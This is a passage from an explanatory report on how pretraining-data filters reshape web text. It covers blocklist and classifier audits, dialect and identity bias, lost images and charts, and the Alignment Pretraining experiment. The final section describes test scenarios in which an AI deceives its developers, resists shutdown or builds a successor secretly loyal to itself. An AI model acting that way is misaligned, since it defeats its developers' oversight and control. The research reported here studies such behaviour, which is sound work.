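Much of the removed text was not obscene. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The researchers also read a small sample of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and judged 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be inoffensive or not sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. The blocklist therefore removed a lot of what its users wanted to remove, but also part of a public debate that people needed the blocked words to discuss.

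In the audit's best-known result, the blocklist removed 42% of documents that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32% of those it labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled as White-aligned English. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers to check C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled as African American English. They found identifiable features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, and in only 23% of those at 0.9 or above. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms and musicians' names. The 42% may therefore partly reflect how the blocklist treats pages about rap music. But Deas and colleagues also found that the blocklist reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect they tracked, so it probably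 did remove such writing disproportionately.

### How WebOrganizer labels pages

Many later developers filter pages with classifiers, which have no list of forbidden words to inspect. The simplest way to learn what kinds of pages a classifier keeps is to label many pages and see which ones it selects.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, built a labelling system for this purpose, WebOrganizer. It gives each page one of 24 topics, such as politics or health, and one of 24 formats, such as news article, personal blog or comment section. They produced the labels in three steps:

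1. They wrote definitions of the categories, had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (a large model from Meta) label sample pages, and revised the definitions where the model was unsure.
2. They trained two small classifiers, one for topics and one for formats, to imitate the large model. Each had 140 million parameters and learned first from a million labels by a cheaper model, then from 80,000 by the large one.
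3. They ran both classifiers on a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

The corpus came from DCLM's pool, so Resiliparse had extracted the text. Wettig and colleagues applied rule-based filters and deduplication, then scored every page with the quality classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. For each classifier, they selected the highest-scoring pages until they had about 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the corpus.

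The format classifier agreed with the large model on 91.8% of test pages overall, and on 80.5% for the format with the lowest agreement. These figures cover only the 79% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident, so agreement on all pages is presumably lower. Errors on this scale could shift the shares somewhat, but are unlikely to explain a nearly threefold difference between the two filters.

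### What the two classifiers select

The table gives the share of the text in selected categories, in percent. The last two rows are topics and the others are formats.

| Category | Before selection | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
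| Essays, editorials and other nonfiction | 6.6 | 13.7 | 11.0 |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

Filtering with FineWeb-Edu's classifier reduces the share of comment sections, but filtering with DCLM's does not. Neither classifier selects against political subjects, and both favour forums with an explicit question-and-answer format, such as Stack Exchange. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also lowers the share of personal blogs, where people publish many of their arguments about AI, but it doubles the share of essays and editorials.

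A higher share does not mean that most comments survive. Both selections keep only 15% of the text, so the fraction of a category that remains is

0.15 × (share after selection / share before selection)

FineWeb-Edu's classifier keeps 8% of the text in comment sections, and DCLM's keeps 22%. DCLM's classifier keeps a smaller share of most other categories, including about 7% of news articles.

If developers train a model on a fixed number of tokens, discussion's share of the filtered data determines how much of the training consists of discussion. The fraction of discussion that each classifier keeps affects whether rare content survives. An unusual objection that appears in only one or two threads has a good chance of disappearing under either classifier.

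### Why the classifiers disagree

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a Llama 3 model rate web pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". They then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. A page earns its third point by introducing concepts relevant to school curricula. It earns its fourth by being consistent in style, with little irrelevant material, like a textbook chapter, and not too advanced for schoolchildren. A thread about whether AI companies can control their systems would probably do poorly on all of these criteria, because its subject is rarely on a school curriculum, its participants write in different styles, and some of them make jokes.

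Tone also affects the score. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports that web pages rephrased in the style of Wikipedia scored higher than the originals on FineWeb-Edu's classifier in all 26 subject areas. A sound objection may therefore score lower when it is written as a comment than when it is written in an encyclopedia's style. The researchers also gave people the original instructions and had them rate the 100 documents whose scores had changed most after rephrasing. These ratings averaged 0.77 points below a language model's, though the gap may be smaller for typical documents.

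For DCLM, Li and colleagues instead trained a classifier to distinguish two sets of examples. The positive examples were synthetic instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5 and posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were random web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the Reddit examples were questions with their highest-voted answers. A classifier trained on popular forum answers can be expected to score forum pages highly, and according to WebOrganizer's figures, filtering with it tripled the share of question-and-answer pages.

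The choice of examples also explains what DCLM's classifier rejects. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examines the documents scored highest and lowest by a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples. It suggests that this classifier may have learned to treat news articles as poor text because news appeared among the negative examples but hardly ever among the positive ones. The fall in the share of news from 9.0% to 3.9% fits this explanation.

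DCLM's classifier may, however, favor threads in which people explain things over threads in which they disagree. The highest-voted answer on r/ExplainLikeImFive usually helps someone who wants to understand a subject, and a reply that disputes it is less likely to be among the classifier's positive examples.

An experiment by Wettig and colleagues suggests that DCLM's classifier is selective within each format. They trained models on randomly chosen pages, matching the mix of topics and formats that each classifier had selected. For FineWeb-Edu, this mix alone reproduced 84% of the classifier's average benefit on nine benchmarks. For DCLM, it reproduced only 35%, so most of the benefit came from which pages the classifier chose within each category. The comment sections that survive DCLM's filter are therefore unlikely to be a typical sample. The experiment did not measure whether they contain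 fewer rebuttals, but someone could find out by reading a few hundred selected and rejected threads.

The two classifiers often select different pages as well as different proportions. When Su and colleagues compared them on Common Crawl text, both classifiers gave a high rating to only 10% of the pages that at least one had rated as high quality. The researchers therefore combined several classifiers, which can keep a good thread that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would reject.

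The best share of comments depends on the benchmark. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two benchmarks. The predicted share of comment sections was 8.7% for MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and 4.8% for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. A developer who chose a filter by its HellaSwag score would tend to remove comments.

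Both approaches remain influential. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses FineWeb-Edu's instructions for other languages, adding only the name of the language, so the same standard for a good page now applies to writing from many countries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) uses both classifiers as baselines for a new one. Its developers sort pages into quality levels and repeat the better ones more often. This is gentler than a single cutoff because a thread with a middling score can stay in the corpus, though the model trains on it less often.

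### What the percentages leave out

WebOrganizer's labels, like Essential-Web's counts, cover only the text that the extractor kept. The figures exclude comments that Resiliparse removed from under articles, so the 8.3% is not an estimate of how much of the web is comments.

The figures can also miss comments that survived extraction. Each page was assigned one format, meant to be its most prominent. A 2,000-word blog post followed by 500 words of comments would probably count as a personal blog, so the comment-section category mainly covers pages where discussion dominates. Wettig and colleagues also merged comment sections with discussion forums because the labelling model had trouble distinguishing the two based on the text. The fall from 8.3% to 4.4% could therefore come from Reddit-like forums, comments under news stories, or both.

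The categories are too broad to show what happens to a particular debate. The published shares before and after filtering cover topics and formats separately, so they do not show whether political comment sections survive more or less often than others. AI has no category of its own, so a thread about AI risk might count as science and technology, software or politics, depending on what its participants emphasise.

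The percentages allow a fair comparison of the two classifiers because both scored the same text, but the shares of comment sections in the released FineWeb-Edu and DCLM corpora may differ from 4.4% and 12.4%. FineWeb's developers extracted their text with Trafilatura, which may have removed comments before FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored the page. DCLM's developers kept about the top 11% by classifier score, a stricter cutoff than in WebOrganizer's test.

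### Whose writing the filters favour

Other audits have compared the people who wrote the text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creators, and took one other page at random from each. It then applied ten filters, six for quality and four for identifying English.

As with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, the results depended on what each filter's developers had treated as good writing. One classifier had learned to prefer pages that Wikipedia cites. When Lucy and colleagues used it to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, it removed 21% of the pages from a group of blogs. The simple rules about length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind developed for its Gopher model removed 19% of the same group, but this was one of their lowest removal rates for any topic. News sites scored well with classifiers trained on pages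 that Reddit users or Wikipedia had linked to, whereas filtering with DCLM's classifier reduces the share of news.

Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of pages by individuals and 28.3% of pages by organisations. The other filters also tended to remove a smaller share of individuals' pages, contrary to the expectation that filters favour institutions. This is partly because many organisations' pages are short lists of products. Gopher's rules removed 47% of pages in a fashion category, where the original content was probably often visual. Once extraction removes the images from such a page, too little text may remain to pass the next filter.

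*AboutMe* identifies who runs a website but not who comments on it, so it cannot show whose replies a filter removes.

Dialect is easier to study in comments because it is a property of the text. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. The classifier they used labelled 0.03% of documents in FineWeb as African American Language, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. Checks by native speakers showed that the classifier is unreliable, but its errors alone are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference. In a separate test, 11 of the 16 filters gave transcripts of spoken dialogue higher scores than they gave tweets or song lyrics in the dialect, so the filters did not penalize conversation in itself.

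Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the strategies they found for filtering harmful text. The filters reduced harmful content but also made vulnerable groups less visible in the data. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited four filters, including C4's blocklist. The blocklist flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people. It flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women, compared with 47.3% for men.

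Stranisci and colleagues calculated these figures only from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they are not the chances that an ordinary sentence about each group would be flagged. The other filters may have flagged more sentences about men, which would lower the blocklist's share of flagged sentences about men and could explain some of the difference.

Two students also read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged, but this figure probably exaggerates how often the filters are wrong overall, because the sample deliberately included many cases on which the automated systems disagreed. The students marked 54 sentences as worth keeping because they expressed a political view. The published example is a hostile claim about the Democratic Party and immigration. All three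 safety models in the audit flagged it, but none of the four training filters did. Developers normally use such safety models to check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. If they used them to clean training text, they would probably remove more political argument than the older filters do.

### Whether filtering changes the balance of opinion

A filter could keep plenty of political text but favour one side. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, where they used language models to classify documents from several corpora. The pretraining corpora had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The classifiers missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones in validation tests, so the true imbalance may be larger.

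The team then compared the corpora on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which they consider the least curated, leaned the same way as the two Olmo 3 corpora on every issue, though the strength of the leaning differed on foreign and economic policy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation mostly preserves the direction of political opinion but can change its strength. This is plausible, but the corpora also draw on different sources, so the differences can't be attributed to filtering alone. A direct test would be to classify the opinions in one pool of pages before and after applying a single filter.

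Ceron and colleagues also asked the models trained on these corpora about the same issues. The models' positions closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the pretraining corpora resemble one another even more closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's positions would match almost any of them, including ones it was not trained on. The researchers caution that the correlation does not show that changing the data would change the model.

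## Missing images and diagrams: Essential-Web and OBELICS

Audits of quality filters can't count missing images because they start from text whose images have already been removed. *Essential-Web v1.0* provides slightly better evidence, since Essential AI ran a classifier over every document in the corpus, and one set of labels records whether content such as images seems to be missing. Corpora that include images provide more direct evidence of what the pages contained.

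### Essential-Web's missing-content labels

The dataset card, Essential AI's *Essential-Web*, defines these codes, along with one for abstaining:

| Code | Label | Typical sign in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No missing content | The text reads as complete |
| 1 | Truncated snippets | Paragraphs that break off |
| 2 | Click-here references | "Download here", with nothing to download |
| 3 | Incoherent flow | Text that is hard to follow without its context |
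| 4 | Missing images or figures | A placeholder, or a reference to an absent image |
| 5 | Missing referenced data | "See Table 3", without the table |
| 6 | Indeterminate | Too little text to judge |

The invented post about AI agents should get code 4 if it loses its chart, because its text still contains the words "As the chart shows".

To produce the labels, Hojel and colleagues first had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, label 104.6 million documents. They then trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters to reproduce its labels. The smaller model runs about 50 times faster, and they used it to label the whole corpus. It can give a document at most two missing-content labels, for the most notable problems, so if a page has broken paragraphs, dead download links and a missing chart, the chart may go unrecorded.

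Nobody appears to have published how often the classifier assigns code 4. The dataset card defines the codes but gives no counts. Anyone could measure the frequency, since every document includes its labels. If the true share were near 1%, a random sample of 100,000 documents would estimate it to within about 0.06 percentage points.

A count like that would be precise, but the labels behind it are unreliable. Hojel and colleagues compared the small model's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a variant of Cohen's kappa:

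κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the share of documents on which two annotators agree, and P_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Annotators count as agreeing if they share at least one label. For missing content, the large Qwen model scored 0.66 on randomly chosen documents, and the small model scored 0.48. The small model averaged 0.71 over all twelve categories and scored lower than it did on missing content in only one. Hojel and colleagues also had six people annotate 1,150 documents, but only for four other categories, so these annotations can't be used to check the missing-content labels.

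Two sets of labels with a kappa of 0.48 can still agree on well over half of the documents. When most documents have the same label, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. If chance agreement were 71%, as it was for the small model's labels of extraction errors, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 85% agreement. That would still be poor for estimating how common a rare problem is. If 1% of documents referred to a missing image, and the classifier found all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about half of its flags would be mistaken.

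In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon (2026) later used the same labels to search for useful documents among pages that a quality score had ranked below the top. For each label value, they trained two models on documents with that value, using 42.8 billion tokens per model. They measured how well the models predicted the correct answers to questions on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Models trained on documents with truncated snippets did worse than models trained on the unfiltered text. This is good evidence that missing content can harm ordinary test performance, but text that breaks off in mid-sentence is a different problem from a missing picture.

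The same paper would itself lose a result if an extractor removed its chart. Varshney and colleagues plot the effect of each label value there, but the only value from the missing-content category that they mention in the text is truncated snippets. The result for missing images appears only in the chart.

Varshney and colleagues did not use the missing-content label in their best filter, which selected for educational level, depth of reasoning and lasting relevance. They also treated the label as noisy, and gave errors on it half the normal weight when they trained a faster classifier. In their corpus, the label was almost unrelated to document type, with a normalised mutual information of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is surprising, because tutorials and research papers probably refer to figures much more often than news articles do. Code 4 may be too rare to affect the statistic,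 or noise in the label may hide the pattern.

### Why the label misses most lost images

The classifier's input is the extracted text, so it can detect an absent image only from the words around it. These invented cases show what follows from that:

| On the original page | Left in the text | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A chart, and "As the chart shows, incidents rose fivefold" | The sentence | Code 4 |
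| A chart, and "Incidents rose fivefold" | The sentence | No missing content |
| A chart that a reader posted as a wordless reply | Nothing | No missing content |
| A chart with a 20-word introduction | The introduction | The document is removed before labelling |
| A stock photo, and "Click the image to enlarge it" | The instruction | Code 2 or 4 |

In the second case, a reader of the text has no reason to suspect that the author gave any evidence. The fourth case arises because *Essential-Web v1.0* applies the usual 50-word minimum before the classifier runs, so pages that are almost all images never get a label, although they have lost the most. The last case is the opposite error, since the missing photo may have been worthless.

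Research papers give some idea of how often people leave an image unmentioned. *DiagramBank* (2026) describes a collection of 57,100 diagrams from 26,751 papers. For each diagram, a program searched the paper for a paragraph containing "Figure" or "Fig." followed closely by the diagram's number, and it found one for 52,052 diagrams (91%). Some of the remaining 5,048 are probably mentioned in ways the program missed, such as "the diagram above". But researchers normally refer to every figure by number, while bloggers rarely number their pictures, so the share of images without a mention is likely to be much higher on ordinary web pages.

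Long documents add a smaller problem. If a document has more than 30,000 characters, the classifier receives 10,000 from the beginning, 10,000 from somewhere in the middle and 10,000 from the end. In a document of 100,000 characters, a single reference to a chart has about a 30% chance of falling within this sample. A report that mentions its figures ten times, at scattered points, would almost certainly have at least one mention in the sample:

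1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97%

So sampling mainly affects long documents with only one or two images.

Code 4 is more useful as a list of pages to extract again than as a filter, since the corpus also records each page's address and its place in Common Crawl's archive. It would make a bad filter because deleting every document with this label would remove pages whose text points readers to the evidence, while keeping pages that show a chart and never mention it.

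### What was on the pages

Interleaved corpora, which keep images in their original positions among the text, give a much better picture of the loss. Hugging Face built one of the first large open examples from 25 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from February 2020 to early 2023. *OBELICS* (2023) gives these counts:

| Stage | Documents | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Text extracted from the snapshots | 41.2 billion | – |
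| After filtering by language, repetition and text quality | 1.1 billion | 3.6 billion links |
| After downloading | – | About 2 billion |
| After filtering images, paragraphs and documents | 365 million | 1.4 billion |
| After removing duplicates, pornography and images whose creators had opted out | 141 million | 353 million |

The 1.1 billion documents had passed tests similar to those used to build text-only corpora. They had an average of 3.3 image links each, even after the developers had removed many logos and other generic pictures. A text-only version of these pages would lose all 3.6 billion images.

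OBELICS, the interleaved corpus, also lost most of its images. The 353 million that remain are about 10% of the original image links, and they accompany 115 billion tokens of text. Much of the loss was deliberate, and a lot of the discarded material was spam or repetition. Download failures removed other images regardless of quality. Hugging Face obtained only 55% of the images it tried to download, presumably because many had moved or disappeared and some servers refused the request.

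An earlier corpus, mmc4, added images to text without restoring the original pages. Its creators started with C4, which is text only, and found the pictures in the original HTML. They then assigned images to passages using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. A chart may therefore end up beside the sentence it matches best, even if the author put it elsewhere. Any caption that C4's line rules deleted is still missing.

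Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *OmniCorpus*, describe a far larger collection from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners.

| Corpus | Documents | Images | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmc4 | 103 million | 585 million | 43 billion |
| OBELICS | 141 million | 353 million | 115 billion |
| OmniCorpus | 2.2 billion | 8.6 billion | 1,696 billion |

OmniCorpus has 8.6 billion images, but about 2.1 billion of them are video frames rather than images from web pages. The frames come from about 10 million video documents, which average 210 images each. The Common Crawl part has about 3.3 billion images, in 988 million documents that average 3.3 images each. The remaining images come from Chinese websites.

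Even OmniCorpus is small compared with text-only corpora. Essential-Web contains 24 trillion tokens. OmniCorpus has about 7% as much text, and OBELICS has about 0.5%.

### How the developers choose images

OBELICS and OmniCorpus use simple rules to remove icons, banners and advertisements, but the rules do not test whether an image contains information. OBELICS drops images that are very small, very large or oddly proportioned, and any whose address contains a word such as "logo". OmniCorpus requires a width and height of at least 150 pixels, and a width between half and twice the height. It also automatically scores images for attractiveness and rejects those below 3.7.

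Applied to some invented images, OmniCorpus's rules have uneven effects:

| Image | Size in pixels | Width / height | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock photo of a robot | 1,200 × 800 | 1.5 | Kept, if attractive enough |
| Bar chart | 800 × 500 | 1.6 | Kept, if attractive enough |
| Timeline of AI incidents | 1,500 × 500 | 3.0 | Dropped |
| Tall infographic | 800 × 3,000 | 0.27 | Dropped |
| Screenshot of a two-line comment | 600 × 120 | 5.0 | Dropped |

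The stock photo passes the shape test and the timeline fails it, although the timeline is much more informative. A plain chart may also score poorly on attractiveness. Li, Chen and colleagues do not report how often charts are removed.

Both corpora also remove images that appear more than ten times. This works well against icons and advertisements but could also remove a famous chart that dozens of articles reproduce and argue about. OBELICS identifies repeated images by their URLs, so copies on different sites can survive. OmniCorpus compares short numerical summaries of the images themselves, which should catch most of those copies, so it is more likely to remove a well-known chart from every page that discusses it.

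Filtering text can separate an image from its explanation. OBELICS discarded paragraphs with too few words or too little punctuation, and a chart caption such as "Reported incidents by year" could fail both tests. The corpus would then contain the chart without its caption, while a text-only corpus usually has only the caption.

Restoring images does not necessarily restore discussion. OmniCorpus uses a modified version of Trafilatura, partly because the standard tool sometimes missed the main text when extracting images. Li, Chen and colleagues list "comments" with advertisements and JavaScript as noise that their version trims. This could mean readers' comments or programmers' notes in the HTML. If it means readers' comments, the corpus may keep a misleading chart but lose the comment that pointed out the mistake. They also scored documents for political content, and a high score may have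 been one reason to discard a document.

### What different kinds of image contribute

The number of images removed from a corpus is a poor measure of the information lost, because some images matter far more than others. Hugging Face's staff examined 250 OBELICS documents by hand. Photographs appeared in 80% of them and graphics such as drawings or cartoons in 29%. Only 5% contained images of structured text, such as slides, tables or scanned pages. That is 12 or 13 documents, so the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. Even so, 5% of the corpus would be about 7 million documents. The staff did not count charts separately, so their results can't be used to estimate how common charts are.

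Removing decorative images loses almost no information. A stock picture of a glowing brain adds nothing to an article about AI, although a picture of a menacing robot at the top of the page may convey the editor's attitude.

Removing most photographs also does little harm when the goal is knowledge that can be put into words. In 90% of the documents in Hugging Face's check, all the images clearly related to the text, and a news story normally names the people and places in its pictures. The loss is greater when the photograph is the evidence, as in an argument about the size of a crowd or the damage to a building.

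Removing charts loses more information because authors often describe a trend in words and leave the numbers in the figure, so the numbers can't be recovered from the text. *HUGO-CS* (2026) used a language model to collect experimental results from the text of papers on cold spray, a process that coats surfaces by firing particles at them. The model missed many experiments because the papers reported them only in figures. *HUGO-CS* doesn't give the share of results lost this way, and the loss may be smaller for ordinary web pages, which contain less data than research papers.

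A diagram of relations is hard to replace for another reason. Suppose a diagram has four boxes, labelled "agent", "reviewer", "customer" and "developer", with arrows for who can stop whom. There are 12 possible arrows between different boxes, and each may be present or absent, which gives

2¹² = 4,096

possible diagrams. A text that only names the four parties leaves all of these open. Listing the arrows in words replaces the diagram completely, but authors often draw one precisely to avoid doing so.

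Screenshots of text vary most. If someone posts a picture of a chatbot's answer and writes "This is alarming", the extracted page contains the reaction but not the answer. The same happens when people argue about a screenshot of somebody else's comment. Unlike the other kinds of image, a screenshot can be turned back into nearly complete text with character recognition software, if the image still exists. Equations stored as images also belong in this group. In Hugging Face's check, 30% of documents had an image with at least one written word, but this includes shop signs and slogans on shirts as well as quoted text.

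A caption or alt text can replace an image if it answers the questions that readers would use the image to answer. These invented captions show the difference:

| Kind of image | Adequate replacement | Inadequate replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | "Flood water has reached the town hall's upper windows" | "The town hall on Tuesday" |
| Chart | "10 incidents in 2024, 22 in 2025 and 50 in 2026" | "Reported incidents by year" |
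| Diagram | "The reviewer can stop the agent, but the customer cannot" | "The approval process" |
| Screenshot | The full wording | "Screenshot of the reply" |

The inadequate captions work on the original page, because a caption's writer can assume that the reader sees the picture. Alt text should do better, since it is meant to describe an image to someone who can't see it, but it is often missing. *Not All Visitors are Bilingual* (2025) measured accessibility text on multilingual websites and found that alt text was absent for an average of 17.1% of images and empty for 25.4%. On other websites the figures were 15.2% and 16.4%. Empty alt text can be correct, because it is the standard way to mark an image as decorative. Alt text that isn't empty may still be only a file path or a placeholder.

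Even real alt text tends to be short. *OBELICS* compares an image's alt text with the surrounding article on a page about a football match between Tottenham and Chelsea. The alt text is little more than the team names and the words "Live Streaming", while the article describes the results of the teams' earlier matches. Turning on an extractor's alt-text setting would therefore recover descriptions of some charts and many photographs, but would probably leave most diagrams unexplained.

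### Effects on what a model knows

Restoring an image does not guarantee that a model will learn what the text left out. Hugging Face tested its corpus by building IDEFICS, a pair of models with 9 and 80 billion parameters. The developers froze LLaMA, a language model trained on text, and an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, then trained new layers to connect them. Models trained on the interleaved documents did better at tasks involving pictures than the same models trained on images paired with short descriptions.

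This shows that the surrounding text is useful for learning to interpret images. It is little evidence of whether training on images improves a model's knowledge when it answers text-only questions, because LLaMA's parameters never changed. The new layers draw information from a picture, so without one, IDEFICS relies almost entirely on what LLaMA had already learned from text.

The experiment suggests that a model can learn a lot about the visible world from words. A language model trained only on text could answer questions about photographs once it was connected to the encoder, without any change to its parameters. It must already have learned enough from text about objects and their uses to interpret the encoder's output. How much the language model and the encoder each contributed is uncertain, since the encoder had learned from images and their descriptions. General knowledge of this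 kind also does not include the values in a particular chart.

Li, Chen and colleagues report that training on interleaved data "maintains the language abilities" of multimodal models, which process both text and images. This answers the reasonable worry that further training on millions of short, often ungrammatical image descriptions could make a language model worse at writing and reasoning. But maintaining these abilities doesn't mean improving them, so the result gives no reason to think that adding images makes a model more knowledgeable in text.

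A direct test would be to train two models on the same documents, one with the images and one without, and ask both text-only questions, including some whose answers appeared only in the images. OmniCorpus suits this test because a developer can remove its images and keep the text. General exams would be a poor measure, as they were for the loss of tables.

Images may bring only a modest benefit, even to a model that trains on them from the start. IDEFICS learned by predicting the next piece of text. In the invented post, the chart helps a model predict the word "fivefold", so training rewards it for comparing the first and last bars. If the text never mentions the middle bar, remembering its value doesn't improve the model's predictions. This kind of training therefore does the least to teach the numbers that appear only in images. Training a model to predict the images too would reward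 it more for storing those numbers, though much of what it learned could be about colours and backgrounds.

Without the chart, a model has to predict "fivefold" from words that give no evidence for the number. Enough such examples might encourage a model to state figures confidently without support. This is a guess based on how training works, and the experiments with interleaved corpora do not establish it.

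### Which pages benefit from training on images

Images help most when a developer can collect them along with the text. A company that runs its own crawler can save a page's images when it visits, before the links break. PDF files normally contain their own figures, so research papers and reports in that format can keep their charts even if the original website disappears. For these sources, training on images from the start could recover much of what text extraction removes, if the filters do not reject the images.

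Images from older web pages are harder to recover. Hugging Face failed to download 45% of the images it tried to get, although the oldest pages were only about three years old when its collection ended. Essential-Web includes snapshots going back to 2013, and a larger share of their images has probably disappeared. Some may survive in other archives.

A multimodal model can have the same gaps as a text-only one if most of its web text comes from a corpus like FineWeb. Training on OBELICS teaches it to interpret charts, but doesn't add the missing charts to FineWeb's documents. That training still helps when a user supplies the right image. Given the chart from the invented post, the model may recognize that the axis is misleading. If the user only asks what was in the post, the model has to answer from what it learned in training, and that copy of the post may have had no chart.

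## Training on text about AI: the Alignment Pretraining experiment

Ceron and colleagues found that models' political positions resembled those in their training data, but could not show that the data caused the resemblance. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the data would change the models, though on a different subject. They trained language models from scratch and varied the AI discourse in the training data, meaning text about AI systems and their behavior, including fiction, news and safety research.

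Alignment Pretraining tests a hypothesis called self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. The web contains many descriptions of such systems, from stories about HAL 9000 to research papers on deception. A model trained to predict this text may behave like the AIs it describes when told that it is an AI assistant. If so, writing about the danger of misalignment could increase it.

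### The four versions

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. It trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, which had already been through Resiliparse, and then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a later stage with longer documents and better text. The versions differed as follows:

- The unfiltered model trained on the ordinary text.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed most documents that mentioned AI, and repeated documents from the rest of the corpus filled the gap.
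- Two other models trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, written by language models. In one version the AI in these documents takes a harmful action, and in the other it considers the harmful action and rejects it.

To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals, or loyal to the AI's own values while appearing to comply. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook.

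The synthetic documents covered the same situations as the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. They included news stories, research papers and film plots. The team wrote none for the textbook questions, so those questions test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the documents.

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned option, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

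| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 |
| With documents about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| With documents about aligned AI | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the documents about misaligned AI removed the model's slight tendency to choose the aligned option on the article questions, but did not create a clear tendency to choose the misaligned one. They made no difference on the textbook questions. The documents about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Adding them to the filtered text instead of the ordinary text gave only slightly better results, at 4% on both sets.

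### What the blocklist caught

The fall from 45% to 31% is the most relevant result for ordinary web text, because it came from removing documents that were already on the web. But the blocklist removed far more than stories about bad AI, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data.

According to the paper's appendix, some terms were enough to remove a document on their own. These included fictional AIs such as Skynet, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and 151 general terms such as "LLM" and "transformer". The filter also removed any document that contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "AI" or "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous" or "kills". The two words could be anywhere in the document. Applied to some invented documents, these rules give the following results:

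| Document | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A story in which Skynet starts a war | Removed | Fictional AI |
| A tutorial on how an LLM works | Removed | Technical term |
| A report on OpenAI's new office | Removed | AI company |
| A guide to how insurance agents assess risk | Probably removed | "Agents" and "risk" |
| A thread rebutting the claim that AI is dangerous | Removed | "AI" and "dangerous" |

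The pair in the fourth row was among the filter's 20 most common triggers. Technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks" dominated that list.

Tice and colleagues deliberately made the filter broad. They labelled 529 documents by hand and added terms until the filter caught all 230 that described AIs or other intelligent beings in conflict with humans, while flagging less than 10% of the training data. Much of what it caught was about science, software, biology, or military and government matters. One published example is a news story about a public hearing on military uses of AI, where people raised concerns but also suggested that AI could reduce civilian casualties. Another is an article that praises AI for diagnosing cancer before warning against its misuse.

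Filtering therefore removed warnings, rebuttals, praise and technical explanations alike. On a separate personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, so its answers moved closer to chance.

That kind of ignorance cannot easily explain the result on the main questions, where the filtered model moved away from 50%. Some of the removed text probably made the misaligned choice more likely, but the experiment can't show which. Finding out would require training separate models, one without the stories of hostile AI, one without the safety research and one without the technical text.

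### What remained after further training

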